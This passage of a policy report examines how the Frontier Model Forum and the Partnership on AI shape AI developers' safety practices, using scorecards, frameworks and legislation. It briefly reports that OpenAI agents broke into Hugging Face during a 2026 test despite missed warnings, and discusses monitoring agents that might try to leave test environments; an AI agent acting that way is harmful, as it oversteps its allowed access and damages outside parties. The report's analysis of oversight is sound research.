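If the same company decided to publish the model's weights, the website would not give it a checklist. The Partnership advises developers of such models to start with staged and restricted access, and says that open release may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. The advice is sensible, and a checklist might have looked like permission. But a company that publishes the weights anyway gets no specific help with the combination of model and release that is hardest to reverse.

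The nearest substitute is the checklist for open models below the frontier, in which the Partnership on AI divides the work among the original developer, companies that adapt the model, services that host it, and developers who build applications with it. The original developer still filters training data and tests the model. It should also test whether further training can remove the safeguards, because anyone with the weights can try. Hosting services can review models and remove those that break their rules, and application developers add filters suited to their products.

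The table compares the controls in this checklist with those for frontier models under restricted and closed release.

| Control | Frontier model, restricted access | Less capable model, open access | Frontier model, closed development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Customers pass identity or eligibility checks | Anyone can download the weights, under a licence that may be hard to enforce | Staff and a few outside testers |
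| Outside testing | External evaluations and red-teaming before release | The developer can give outside researchers controlled access | External red-teaming, but no separate guideline on external evaluations |
| Monitoring | The developer monitors use continuously | The developer follows public reports, and hosts monitor the models they run | No guideline |
| Incident reports | The developer accepts reports and notifies regulators and partners of critical incidents | Developers, hosts and application makers all set up channels | No guideline |
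| Withdrawal | The developer can restrict, suspend or retire the model | The developer can end its support, but copies remain in use | No guideline |

The Partnership acknowledges that its advice on open models has limits. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. Users can also avoid watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI output, more easily because they can run the model without the program that adds them. The Partnership suggests research into safeguards that are hard to remove, including models that stop working if someone tampers with them, but says this research is at an early stage.

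For closed development, where a frontier model stays inside the company, the Partnership on AI applies only eight of the 22 guidelines. The eight exclude the pre-systems card, public reporting and incident reporting. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, which contradicts the Partnership's apparent assumption that a model without customers could do little harm to outsiders. A revised checklist should cover monitoring and incident reporting for internal models too, especially those that can use the internet.

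No such revision seems likely soon. The guidance is still online, but in July 2026 the newest entry under "Latest Updates" was two years old. The page still gave Google's Bard as an example of a chatbot, although Google renamed it Gemini in February 2024. The checklist for closed development also mistakenly contains the definition of restricted access. In the original 2023 document, the Partnership on AI promised regular updates to its categories and yearly examples of companies applying the guidance. The page still describes both as plans. The Partnership followed up on one part of the guidance in a 2025 report on how developers document their models, but it no longer seems to maintain the guidance as a whole.

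### Endorsement and reporting on synthetic media

The Partnership went further with its synthetic media framework by asking organisations to endorse it publicly and then report on how they used it. The framework covers three groups: those who build the tools, those who create media with them, and those who distribute the results. All three should be open about what is synthetic. They can use direct disclosure, such as a visible label, or indirect disclosure, such as a record of origin embedded in the file.

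Ten organisations endorsed the framework when it came out in February 2023, according to the Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. They were Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and three start-ups that make synthetic video or voices (Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher). The technology non-profit Meedan noted when it signed up that Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined since the launch. Code for Africa, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the child-protection charity Thorn and the image-authentication company Truepic joined at the same time as Meedan, bringing the number of supporters to 18.

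Supporters of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* agree to join a community of practice, attend meetings and contribute a case study or analysis every year. The Partnership on AI (PAI) says it will not audit or certify them. It compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

The Partnership got a case study from every supporter. It published ten in March 2024 along with one of its own, five more that November, and the last three, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, in 2025. But its website lists only one from each organisation, although the reports were meant to be yearly and the first ten supporters should have produced at least two each by early 2025. A second round could have shown whether companies had kept their promises or changed their practices.

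Some of the cases contain details that outsiders would not otherwise have known. The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) describes how the BBC used AI to replace people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. CBC News considered using AI for a similar purpose but decided against it, partly because the software's supplier took too little responsibility for moderating content. D-ID, which made videos of dead victims of domestic violence, asked the victims' families for consent and let them help write the scripts.

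In other cases, one company depended on another. TikTok and Bumble both wanted the makers of AI tools to embed records of origin in their output, which would help the two platforms detect synthetic images. A body made up only of AI developers might have missed this need. Adobe was already embedding such records with C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records to media files, and OpenAI added it to its DALL·E image generator in early 2024. But OpenAI had its own reasons to adopt a standard that was spreading through the industry, so the timing is weak evidence that the framework caused the change.

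Companies could choose their own subjects, so the level of detail varied widely. One could write about a difficult decision while another described its general policy, although the Partnership pressed all of them for more detail. Synthesia gave examples of videos on sexual health and cryptocurrency that were hard to judge, while others acknowledged such difficulties only in general terms. OpenAI stopped its image generator from depicting public figures such as Barack Obama, and the Partnership said it would be useful for OpenAI to be more open about how it had weighed the danger of such images against the value of satire.

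Five of the 18 studies came from civil society or academic organisations that mostly analysed problems in the field. The other 13 were organisations' accounts of their own work, and nobody independent checked them. These accounts cannot show how often companies followed the framework in cases they did not choose to describe, or whether labels made people harder to deceive, because the framework did not require companies to measure that effect. If every company had reported the same figures each year, such as the share of its AI-generated images that carried a record of origin, readers could have compared companies and followed their progress.

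The Partnership explained that it required reports because critics often accuse voluntary frameworks of "providing a facade of rigor", and because companies do often use such frameworks to avoid regulation. It could not make supporters follow the framework, but it could insist that they describe what they were doing. This is more than the Forum has publicly required of its members, though a company can meet the requirement without changing its conduct.

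After the first round of cases, the Partnership also planned several revisions to the framework, including advice on using the likeness of dead or missing people, more than one form of disclosure where possible, and clearer thresholds for when media is synthetic enough to need a label. The framework's main text still lacks all three, even though the same web page includes the case studies from 2025.

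Some of the lessons appear in a separate document, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, which Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) wrote for the Partnership. They recommend consulting relatives or estates about dead people and seeking consent even when someone's data is publicly available. They also ask for industry-wide thresholds for significant edits, which leaves part of this problem to the industry. They call the 18 cases a "limited sample". Supporters had not endorsed these recommendations when they signed up to the framework, so the recommendations have less formal backing than the framework.

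### Earlier projects and what became of them

The Partnership was trying to turn principles into routine practice years before generative AI became popular. In 2019 it started ABOUT ML to set out how to document machine-learning systems well, according to AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019). Developers were meant to record what data they used, how they built a system and what its limits were, so that others could judge whether it suited their purposes. The Partnership's *ABOUT ML 2021* compares the project's aim with the technical standards that let people trust aeroplanes and electrical appliances.

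ABOUT ML produced a revised reference document rather than a standard of that kind. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource* now presents the project's output as a library with reading plans for different users. The deployment guidance retains the underlying idea. It calls for a key ingredient list and recommends established formats such as model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's uses and limits.

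The Partnership's safety-critical AI programme also wrote a report on when researchers should publish work that others could misuse. doc.surf's *Partnership on AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, records that the Partnership cited this report in a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in August 2021. The same programme later developed the deployment guidance, which applies a similar caution to companies' products by advising them to release frontier models in stages.

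The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership announced in November 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It later moved to a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, but the Partnership still suggested in its 2024 checklist for open models that companies contribute anonymised reports to it. An advantage over case studies is that outsiders can add incidents that a company would rather not discuss.

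### Agents, businesses and measurement

Since 2025 the Partnership has moved its safety work towards AI agents and the businesses that use them. In the Partnership's *Agents of Change*, its chief executive justified the move by saying that agents can do more damage when they fail, for example by releasing private information. A grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped start the work, and the Partnership began forming a new steering committee on AI safety to continue it.

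The Partnership on AI's first report on the subject, in September 2025, was about detecting agents' failures as they happen. The Partnership argued that the need for this depends on what is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly adjusted system may give operators too many warnings or miss the serious ones. A company could therefore monitor an agent that moves money much more closely than one that only drafts replies. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a monitoring system also needs someone who understands the warning and has the authority to stop the agent.

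The Partnership on AI says a later report found that common software for building agents does not reliably produce the records businesses need for monitoring. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar argues for building monitoring systems before a serious public failure makes them urgent. She leads the Partnership's AI safety programme and led the work on the deployment guidance. The Partnership is now also studying AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy a system is, much as an independent inspector would.

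Businesses outside the AI industry have become more prominent in the Partnership on AI. It held a forum on AI governance with the bank JPMorganChase in February 2026, and in March it announced new board leadership from the BBC's research department, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector. This gives the Partnership another possible way to influence developers. A bank that refuses to buy an agent without adequate records could change a developer's product faster than a published recommendation could, though the bank will care most about risks to its own business.

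The Partnership's most ambitious recent plan is about measurement. On 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub and an accompanying annual assessment. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". The Hub will open to the public in spring 2027.

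The Hub could repeat the main weakness of the synthetic media cases, because organisations will again document their own actions. The announcement does not explain how anyone will verify what they submit. The annual report could help if its writers examine evidence that companies did not select, name the companies that refused to provide any, and use the same measures each year. But the field they assess will include the Partnership's own partners, some of which are helping to pay for the project. The Partnership named BBC StoryWorks and an AI policy programme at the think tank New America as early contributors, and neither develops frontier models.

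Frontier safety no longer seems to be a main focus of the Partnership, if the term means preventing the most capable models from helping with weapons or escaping human control. AI safety is still one of its research areas, alongside labour, human connection, business use and public policy. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) lists the themes of its July 2026 partner gathering as AI's present effects, accountability and who takes part in decisions. The Partnership's work on agents does overlap with frontier safety, since the same monitoring could catch an agent making a mistaken payment or trying to leave a test environment. However, that work is aimed mainly at businesses that deploy agents, and the Partnership has not updated its checklists for frontier model developers since 2024.

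## Whether developers adopt what the two bodies recommend

The clearest evidence that developers adopt practices because the Forum or the Partnership recommends them would be a practice that companies adopt only after the recommendation, that they describe in the guidance's wording, and that spreads further among members than among similar non-members. Hardly any publicly documented practice clearly meets all three conditions.

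### A test for the effect of membership

The comparison between members and outsiders can be written as a formula, which economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

The outsiders' change is an estimate of what members would have done anyway. Subtracting it leaves the part that membership might explain.

Frontier safety frameworks are a good place to start, because all six Forum members and ten outsiders promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. Three of the members had already done so by then, and apparently none of the outsiders had. METR later compared 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These include policies from all six members but only four of the ten outsiders (Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI). The members' share therefore rose from 50% to 100% and the outsiders'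 from 0% to 40%:

effect = (100 − 50) − (40 − 0) = 10 percentage points

One more outsider with a framework would have reduced this to zero. But the formula understates the contrast, because only three members had yet to write a framework, and all three did, compared with four of the ten outsiders. Even that difference could be due to chance. If seven of these 13 companies had published frameworks for reasons unrelated to the Forum, all three members would have been among the seven about 12% of the time.

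The Forum's entry test makes self-selection a bigger problem. The formula corrects for a constant head start, but not for members that were already improving faster. In an invented example, members go from following five recommended practices to eight, while outsiders go from two to three. The formula subtracts the outsiders' gain from the members' gain and gives an effect of two practices. But if the members' larger safety teams would have added three practices without any Forum, the true effect is zero. Company size matters for the same reason, since the largest companies also face more pressure from governments and journalists.

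If developers outside the Forum learn from its public briefs, their scores also rise, and comparing them with members understates the Forum's effect. There is also little data on the four founding members from before the Forum's launch in July 2023, because few people were measuring safety practices systematically then. Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, are better test cases.

### What members put in their frameworks

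METR's comparison also covers what the policies contain. The table sorts some of its results by Forum membership. The six non-members are Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

| Element of the policy | Forum members (of 6) | Outsiders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Capability elicitation | 6 | 1 |
| How often to evaluate | 6 | 3 |
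| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
| How the company will update the policy | 6 | 6 |

The widest gap between Forum members and the other companies is in capability elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do before judging it safe. All six members include it, as does one of the six other companies. If seven of the 12 companies had included it at random, all six members would have been among them less than 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because elicitation has the widest gap of any row in the table. The timing is also consistent with the Forum's influence, since it recommended such methods in its December 2024 taxonomy and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks two months later.

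This is probably the best evidence in the frameworks that a recommendation influenced developers, but the three companies could also have copied elicitation from the other members' published policies. G42 included elicitation in its framework without being a member.

In Microsoft's case, the Forum's influence is hard to separate from that of other connections. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Microsoft 75% in an early scoring of companies' safety policies. Microsoft lost points mainly because its section on responsible scaling referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. By February 2025 Microsoft had its own framework. But OpenAI was Microsoft's business partner as well as a fellow founder of the Forum, and Microsoft had already been relying on OpenAI's approach.

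A company can also publish a framework and still score poorly on safety. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Microsoft 3% overall in July 2025, five months after its framework came out. xAI, which is outside the Forum, also scored 3%, and Anthropic scored 27%. Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment, the category with the most weight. On sharing information about risks, xAI scored 28% while Meta and Microsoft scored 0%, although both had signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement in March. An outside scorer cannot see confidential sharing, so these scores are weak evidence about the agreement, but they are better evidence that membership did not make Meta and Microsoft more open in public.

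### Independent scorecards

Forum members scored highest in a study of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The six Forum members took the top six places, with at least 60% each, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for all 16 was 53%, so the other ten must have averaged less than 50%.

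The scoring slightly favours members. Two indicators concern taking part in a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so Forum membership could add up to seven percentage points. That is too little to explain the whole gap. A more serious difficulty is that all six members signed the commitments in July 2023, while nearly all the outsiders signed in September or later. The White House approached the members first, presumably because they mattered most. Some outsiders hardly develop models, so promises about protecting model weights didn't suit them well.

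Wang and colleagues also found that 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, scored zero on model-weight security. The Forum had published a brief on foundational security practices five months before the cut-off date, but Meta showed no public sign of adopting it. Meta may have followed the brief without saying so, and a company that gives away the weights of many of its models has less to protect.

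#### Transparency scores

The results look quite different on a wider measure of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 kinds of information, from training data to policies on misuse. The five Forum members scored averaged about 38 points and the eight outsiders about 42. Microsoft declined to take part. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

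The index also supplies "before" and "after" figures, since many of the companies had scores in 2024. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29, an average fall of 11.2. Among outsiders, IBM rose by 31 points and the business software company Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37, an average rise of 3.3:

effect = −11.2 − 3.3 = −14.5 points

The negative estimate does not show that Forum membership made companies much less transparent, because it depends heavily on which outsiders are included. Without IBM, the effect shrinks to −0.7, and without Mistral it grows to −34.7. Including a fourth outsider, AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, would reduce the effect somewhat. More than half of the indicators were also new in 2025, so part of each company's change comes from a different test. The founding members had already joined the Forum by 2024, so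 their 2024 scores don't measure their transparency before membership.

The Forum has never tried to make companies disclose their training data or energy use, so it is fairer to compare scores only in the areas it works on. In the index's category for risks, members averaged 40% and other companies about 28%. In the category for safeguards built into the model, members averaged 52% and other companies again about 28%. Members did better in these two categories, although they did slightly worse overall. The Forum's influence could explain this, but so could the fact that members have unusually powerful models and therefore more dangers to assess.

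The members' scores differed widely even on these subjects. Meta scored nothing for safeguards, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 80%. Wan and colleagues credited only four companies with evaluating risks before release and reporting the results at release: Forum members Anthropic and OpenAI, and non-members AI21 Labs and IBM. The Forum's first brief on best practices was about safety evaluation before release, yet more than a year after its publication, Amazon, Google and Meta did not earn this point.

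Similar behaviour among members isn't good evidence of coordination either. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, both outside the Forum, matched on 88. Meta's results were closer to those of Alibaba and xAI than to those of any other Forum member. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, though they thought it might coordinate how members fulfil promises to governments.

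#### The AI Safety Index

The most recent large scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Forum member | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
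|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

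The four members averaged 2.07 and the five outsiders 0.64. All four members scored higher than every outsider, both overall and on their frameworks. But the index has no scores for Amazon or Microsoft, the two members with the least public record of biological testing. All four members answered the institute's survey, but Z.ai was the only outsider that did. Since the survey answers were part of the evidence, some of the gap may reflect willingness to answer the survey.

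Forum members have not always outperformed non-members. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI and Z.ai ranked above Meta, a Forum member, in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) described a clear divide between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and everyone else, including Meta. The three companies' early start on frameworks seems to have mattered more than their Forum membership.

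Meta then rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. With letter grades converted to points, the members' average did not change between the two editions and the outsiders' fell by about 0.6, so the formula gives an effect of +0.6. Most of that comes from xAI and DeepSeek dropping from D to F. All four members had joined the Forum long before the earlier edition, so this result cannot show what joining did. At most, it shows that members' grades have recently stayed the same on average while some outsiders' grades fell.

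A developer can also publish a framework without fully putting it into practice. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of their frameworks, though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own survey answer. It said OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still implementing theirs, two years or more after publishing the first versions. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's policy, but the institute said xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

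Developers can also back away from practices they have adopted. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. The Forum may have helped spread such commitments, but it did not keep its members from weakening them.

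### The Partnership's own measurements

Unlike the Forum, the Partnership has publicly measured how far developers follow a set of practices it recommends. Its two reports cover only what happens after a company releases a model.

The first report, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, covers 12 providers: the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, BigCode, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. It divides four broad practices into 18 smaller processes and rates 17 of them by how many providers had adopted each by November 2024. "Low" means one to three providers, or only partial adoption. "Medium" means four to six, and "high" means seven or more. The report does not rate quality, so a thin disclosure could count as much as a thorough one.

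The second report came out in April 2026. Smith (2026) lists the report's 13 providers in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek are included for the first time, and BigCode and Inflection are no longer included. The same two authors reviewed more than 150 documents and assessed 19 processes. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates progress separately for "practice leaders" and for the rest of the field.

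| Practice | Adoption in November 2024 | Leaders' progress, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the models | Two processes none, two low, one unrated | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Three low, one medium, one high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | One none, one low, two medium | Moderate | Limited |
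| Share user feedback | Two low, one medium, one high | Moderate | Moderate |

(The Partnership's web page gives both "limited" and "moderate" for the rest of the field on usage information.)

In November 2024, 11 of the 17 rated processes had low adoption or none. The two with high adoption were fairly easy: announcing staff or money for work on social effects, and explaining how users can send feedback. No provider had created tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, or used watermarks or other identifiers to track how people used its models. None systematically reported AI incidents to a third party, although the Partnership had announced its incident database four years earlier.

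The synthetic media framework did not do much better by this measure. The 12 providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all endorsed the framework. Yet adoption was low for reporting on synthetic content, such as how often people encounter its labels. This was partly because some of the models could not generate images or sound, but the companies that endorsed the framework still reported little about its effects.

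Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had business reasons to act, such as wanting feedback to train their models. This finding implies that companies would probably have adopted the most popular practices without encouragement.

By 2026 the public knew more about how people use AI and how it might affect the labour market, but still little about how often models cause harm. The Partnership on AI found that providers disclosed reports of child sexual abuse material but not how common other misuse was. Providers gave more attention to feedback on security than to feedback on wider safety concerns. They had also warned about risks to entry-level workers but had not published research on worker abuse or on how they source labour. That makes it hard to check whether they pay data workers what the 2023 guidance recommends.

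Neither report can show how much of this was due to the Partnership. The first counts how many providers adopted each process, while the second describes progress in words like "moderate", so nobody can calculate the change from one to the other. The Partnership also doesn't compare its partners with other companies, though it easily could, since it lists seven of the 13 providers as partners (the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and not the other six.

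The transparency index allows a rough version of this comparison for usage data, the first of the Partnership's four practices. The five partners in the index averaged 24% and the eight other companies 25%. Scores varied widely within both groups. IBM, a founder of the Partnership, scored 80%, while Google and Meta scored 0%. Among the other companies, Writer scored 100% and xAI 0%. This comparison covers a single point in time and has no earlier baseline, but it shows no sign that partners disclose more.

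Pratt and Tanjaya repeatedly present Anthropic's publications on how people use Claude as an example for others to build on, but Anthropic is not a member of the Partnership. The Partnership may have influenced Anthropic through the employee who helped draft the 2023 guidance, but it is at least as likely that the Partnership learned from Anthropic.

### Citations in company documents

A company that credits one of the two bodies in its own documents can link a practice to its source more directly than any score can. The best example is Anthropic's statement that laboratories shared the Virology Capabilities Test through the Forum, because it names both the test and the route. The statement is good evidence that the test spread through the Forum, but not that laboratories would have acted differently without it.

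Most citations would be weak evidence that a developer had adopted a body's recommendations. If a company mentions that it belongs to the Forum, that shows only membership. If it cites a Forum brief beside a definition, someone on its staff has probably read the brief, but the company may have chosen the definition first and looked for a respectable reference afterwards. A citation would be much stronger evidence if the company also changed a test or threshold after the brief appeared and explained why. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a body had no influence, because engineers rarely record which idea they picked up at which meeting.

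Outside graders can also give a citation too much weight. In its evidence on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute included the same paragraph about the Forum's information-sharing agreement under both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that had sent dozens of warnings would have received the same credit as one that had sent none.

Some of the clearest signs of outside influence in company documents point to sources other than the Forum and the Partnership. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how it will report incidents under California's AI law and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident, which suggests that the Forum had not persuaded its members to adopt a common policy on this. Google added harmful manipulation to its frontier safety framework, and Wan and colleagues connect this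 to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names the same risk. Google's addition closely matches an item on an official list and came soon after the list appeared, and evidence of this kind is scarce for the Forum and the Partnership.

The transparency index also influenced what companies disclosed and how. It gave companies sample answers for each indicator, and IBM copied their format in almost every disclosure. Some companies published information about protecting model weights for the first time because the index asked for it. After seeing their first scores, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators on average, which raised their final scores by almost ten points. The index asked each company for specific information, published a score for each by name, and did so again in later editions. The Forum does none of this in public, and the Partnership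 has so far reported mostly on the field as a whole.

### Embedded assessors and other routes between companies

An important practice, embedding outside assessors in a developer, recently passed from one Forum member to another with no visible help from either body. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. About a month later OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

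This goes well beyond the Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments, which recommended them "where appropriate". That report may have made the idea more familiar, and staff from the two companies could have discussed it at Forum meetings. But METR worked with both companies and could have carried the arrangement from one to the other. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to match a rival's public move when both companies were under pressure over their agents' behaviour. If the Forum had been the main channel, one would expect common terms for the assessors' access or a joint announcement by several members. Instead, the two companies set different terms a month apart.

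The example of embedded assessors therefore shows that a demanding practice can spread quickly without a formal body to pass it on. The Forum may still be useful for other practices. A company can copy what a rival announces just by reading the announcement, but a shared test for dangerous virology knowledge needs someone to pay for it and distribute it safely.

Law is the strongest alternative explanation for recent changes in frameworks. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and penalties apply from August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to describe in detail how they handle each part of their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can exceed $1 million. The institute's *AI Safety Index* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and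 xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Because xAI did so without belonging to the Forum, the deadlines explain the pattern better than membership does.

Even so, linking a voluntary code to a law does not guarantee adoption. Mistral signed the EU's code but had still not published a framework as of June 2026. Meta refused to sign the code but improved its framework. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, so the law may still have prompted the improvement.

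Customers may also influence how much developers disclose. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have reason to ask how the developer made and tested it. None of the three belongs to the Forum. IBM belongs to the Partnership, but its commercial interest in being trusted seems enough to explain its score.

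Government institutes can also spread safety practices among developers. They increasingly evaluate models before release, and an institute that tests several companies' models can compare the companies' methods and press each company to use the better ones. Its influence would be hard to distinguish from the Forum's because both deal with many of the same companies at the same time.

People also take practices with them when they change jobs or work on several projects. Kevin Klyman, a Stanford researcher who worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. He then stopped working on the index, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index, also helped write the EU's code. If Google's disclosures improve in the next few years, public documents alone are unlikely to show whether the cause was the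 code, the index, a new employee who knows both, or a conversation at the Forum.

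## How the bodies' documents enter laws and official standards

New laws explain recent changes in developers' frameworks better than Forum membership does. But the Forum and the Partnership could have influenced those changes indirectly, if lawmakers took terms or ideas from their documents. The two bodies' guidance would then reach companies such as xAI and Mistral, which belong to neither but must obey the law wherever they sell their models.

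### From a comment letter to a legal duty

Both bodies can comment on draft rules. In the United States, much of this work goes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance for companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models. In 2025 NIST invited comments on an outline for a standard on testing AI, and promised to consider those received by 12 September for its first public draft. The Forum's letter is dated 12 September. When CAISI later requested information about the security of AI agents, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the responses for NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

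A seat on an official group can give a body a say before a draft is open for comment. The Frontier Model Forum joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, five months before the institute published its first draft guidance on misuse. Bodies can also use testimony. In June 2026, the Forum's director used it to draw Congress's attention to a new standards project.

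INCITS 594 is a planned US standard for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. INCITS is a committee that writes information technology standards under rules approved by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes an endorsement from Meserole, the Forum's director, and lists him as moderator of a public session on the project with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The announcement's examples of risk, advanced cyber and biological threats, are also the Forum's main concerns. In his testimony, Meserole cited the project as an effort to standardise frontier AI frameworks. Anyone with an interest can apply to take part, so the Forum will not control the text.

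A finished standard could quickly gain legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy, how they approach "incorporating national standards". The Act also mentions international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A Forum brief could plausibly count as an industry-consensus best practice without any standards body adopting it. The duty is limited, however, because a developer only has to describe its approach.

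The European route is longer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it says they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. In its September 2025 letter, the Forum asked NIST to pass its guidance on advanced AI to the international standards committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. A Forum report could therefore become part of a NIST draft, then of an international standard that a company uses to show European regulators it complies with the Act. There is no public sign that any Forum text has yet completed all these steps.

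### The Forum's vocabulary in the frontier laws

Much of the Forum's vocabulary has close equivalents in the EU code's safety chapter and in the state laws. The table compares them.

| | The Forum | EU rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the policy | Frontier AI safety framework; from June 2025, frontier AI framework | Safety and Security Framework | Frontier AI framework (California) |
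| Levels that trigger action | Capability thresholds | Systemic risk tiers, which the company describes and justifies | Thresholds that the company defines (California) |
| Outside testing | Third-party assessments "where appropriate" | Independent external evaluations | The company describes how it uses third parties (California) |
| Which models count | Those that outperform every model widely deployed for at least 12 months | Presumption above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |

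The dates make it unlikely that the Frontier Model Forum was the main source. The Forum traces safety frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR in late 2023. It published its first brief on the subject in November 2024, after the Seoul commitments and in the same month as the first draft of the EU code. Its February 2025 brief on thresholds was early enough to influence later drafts. But its report on third-party assessments appeared on 4 August 2025, 25 days after the final code, so the idea cannot have entered the code from the published report.

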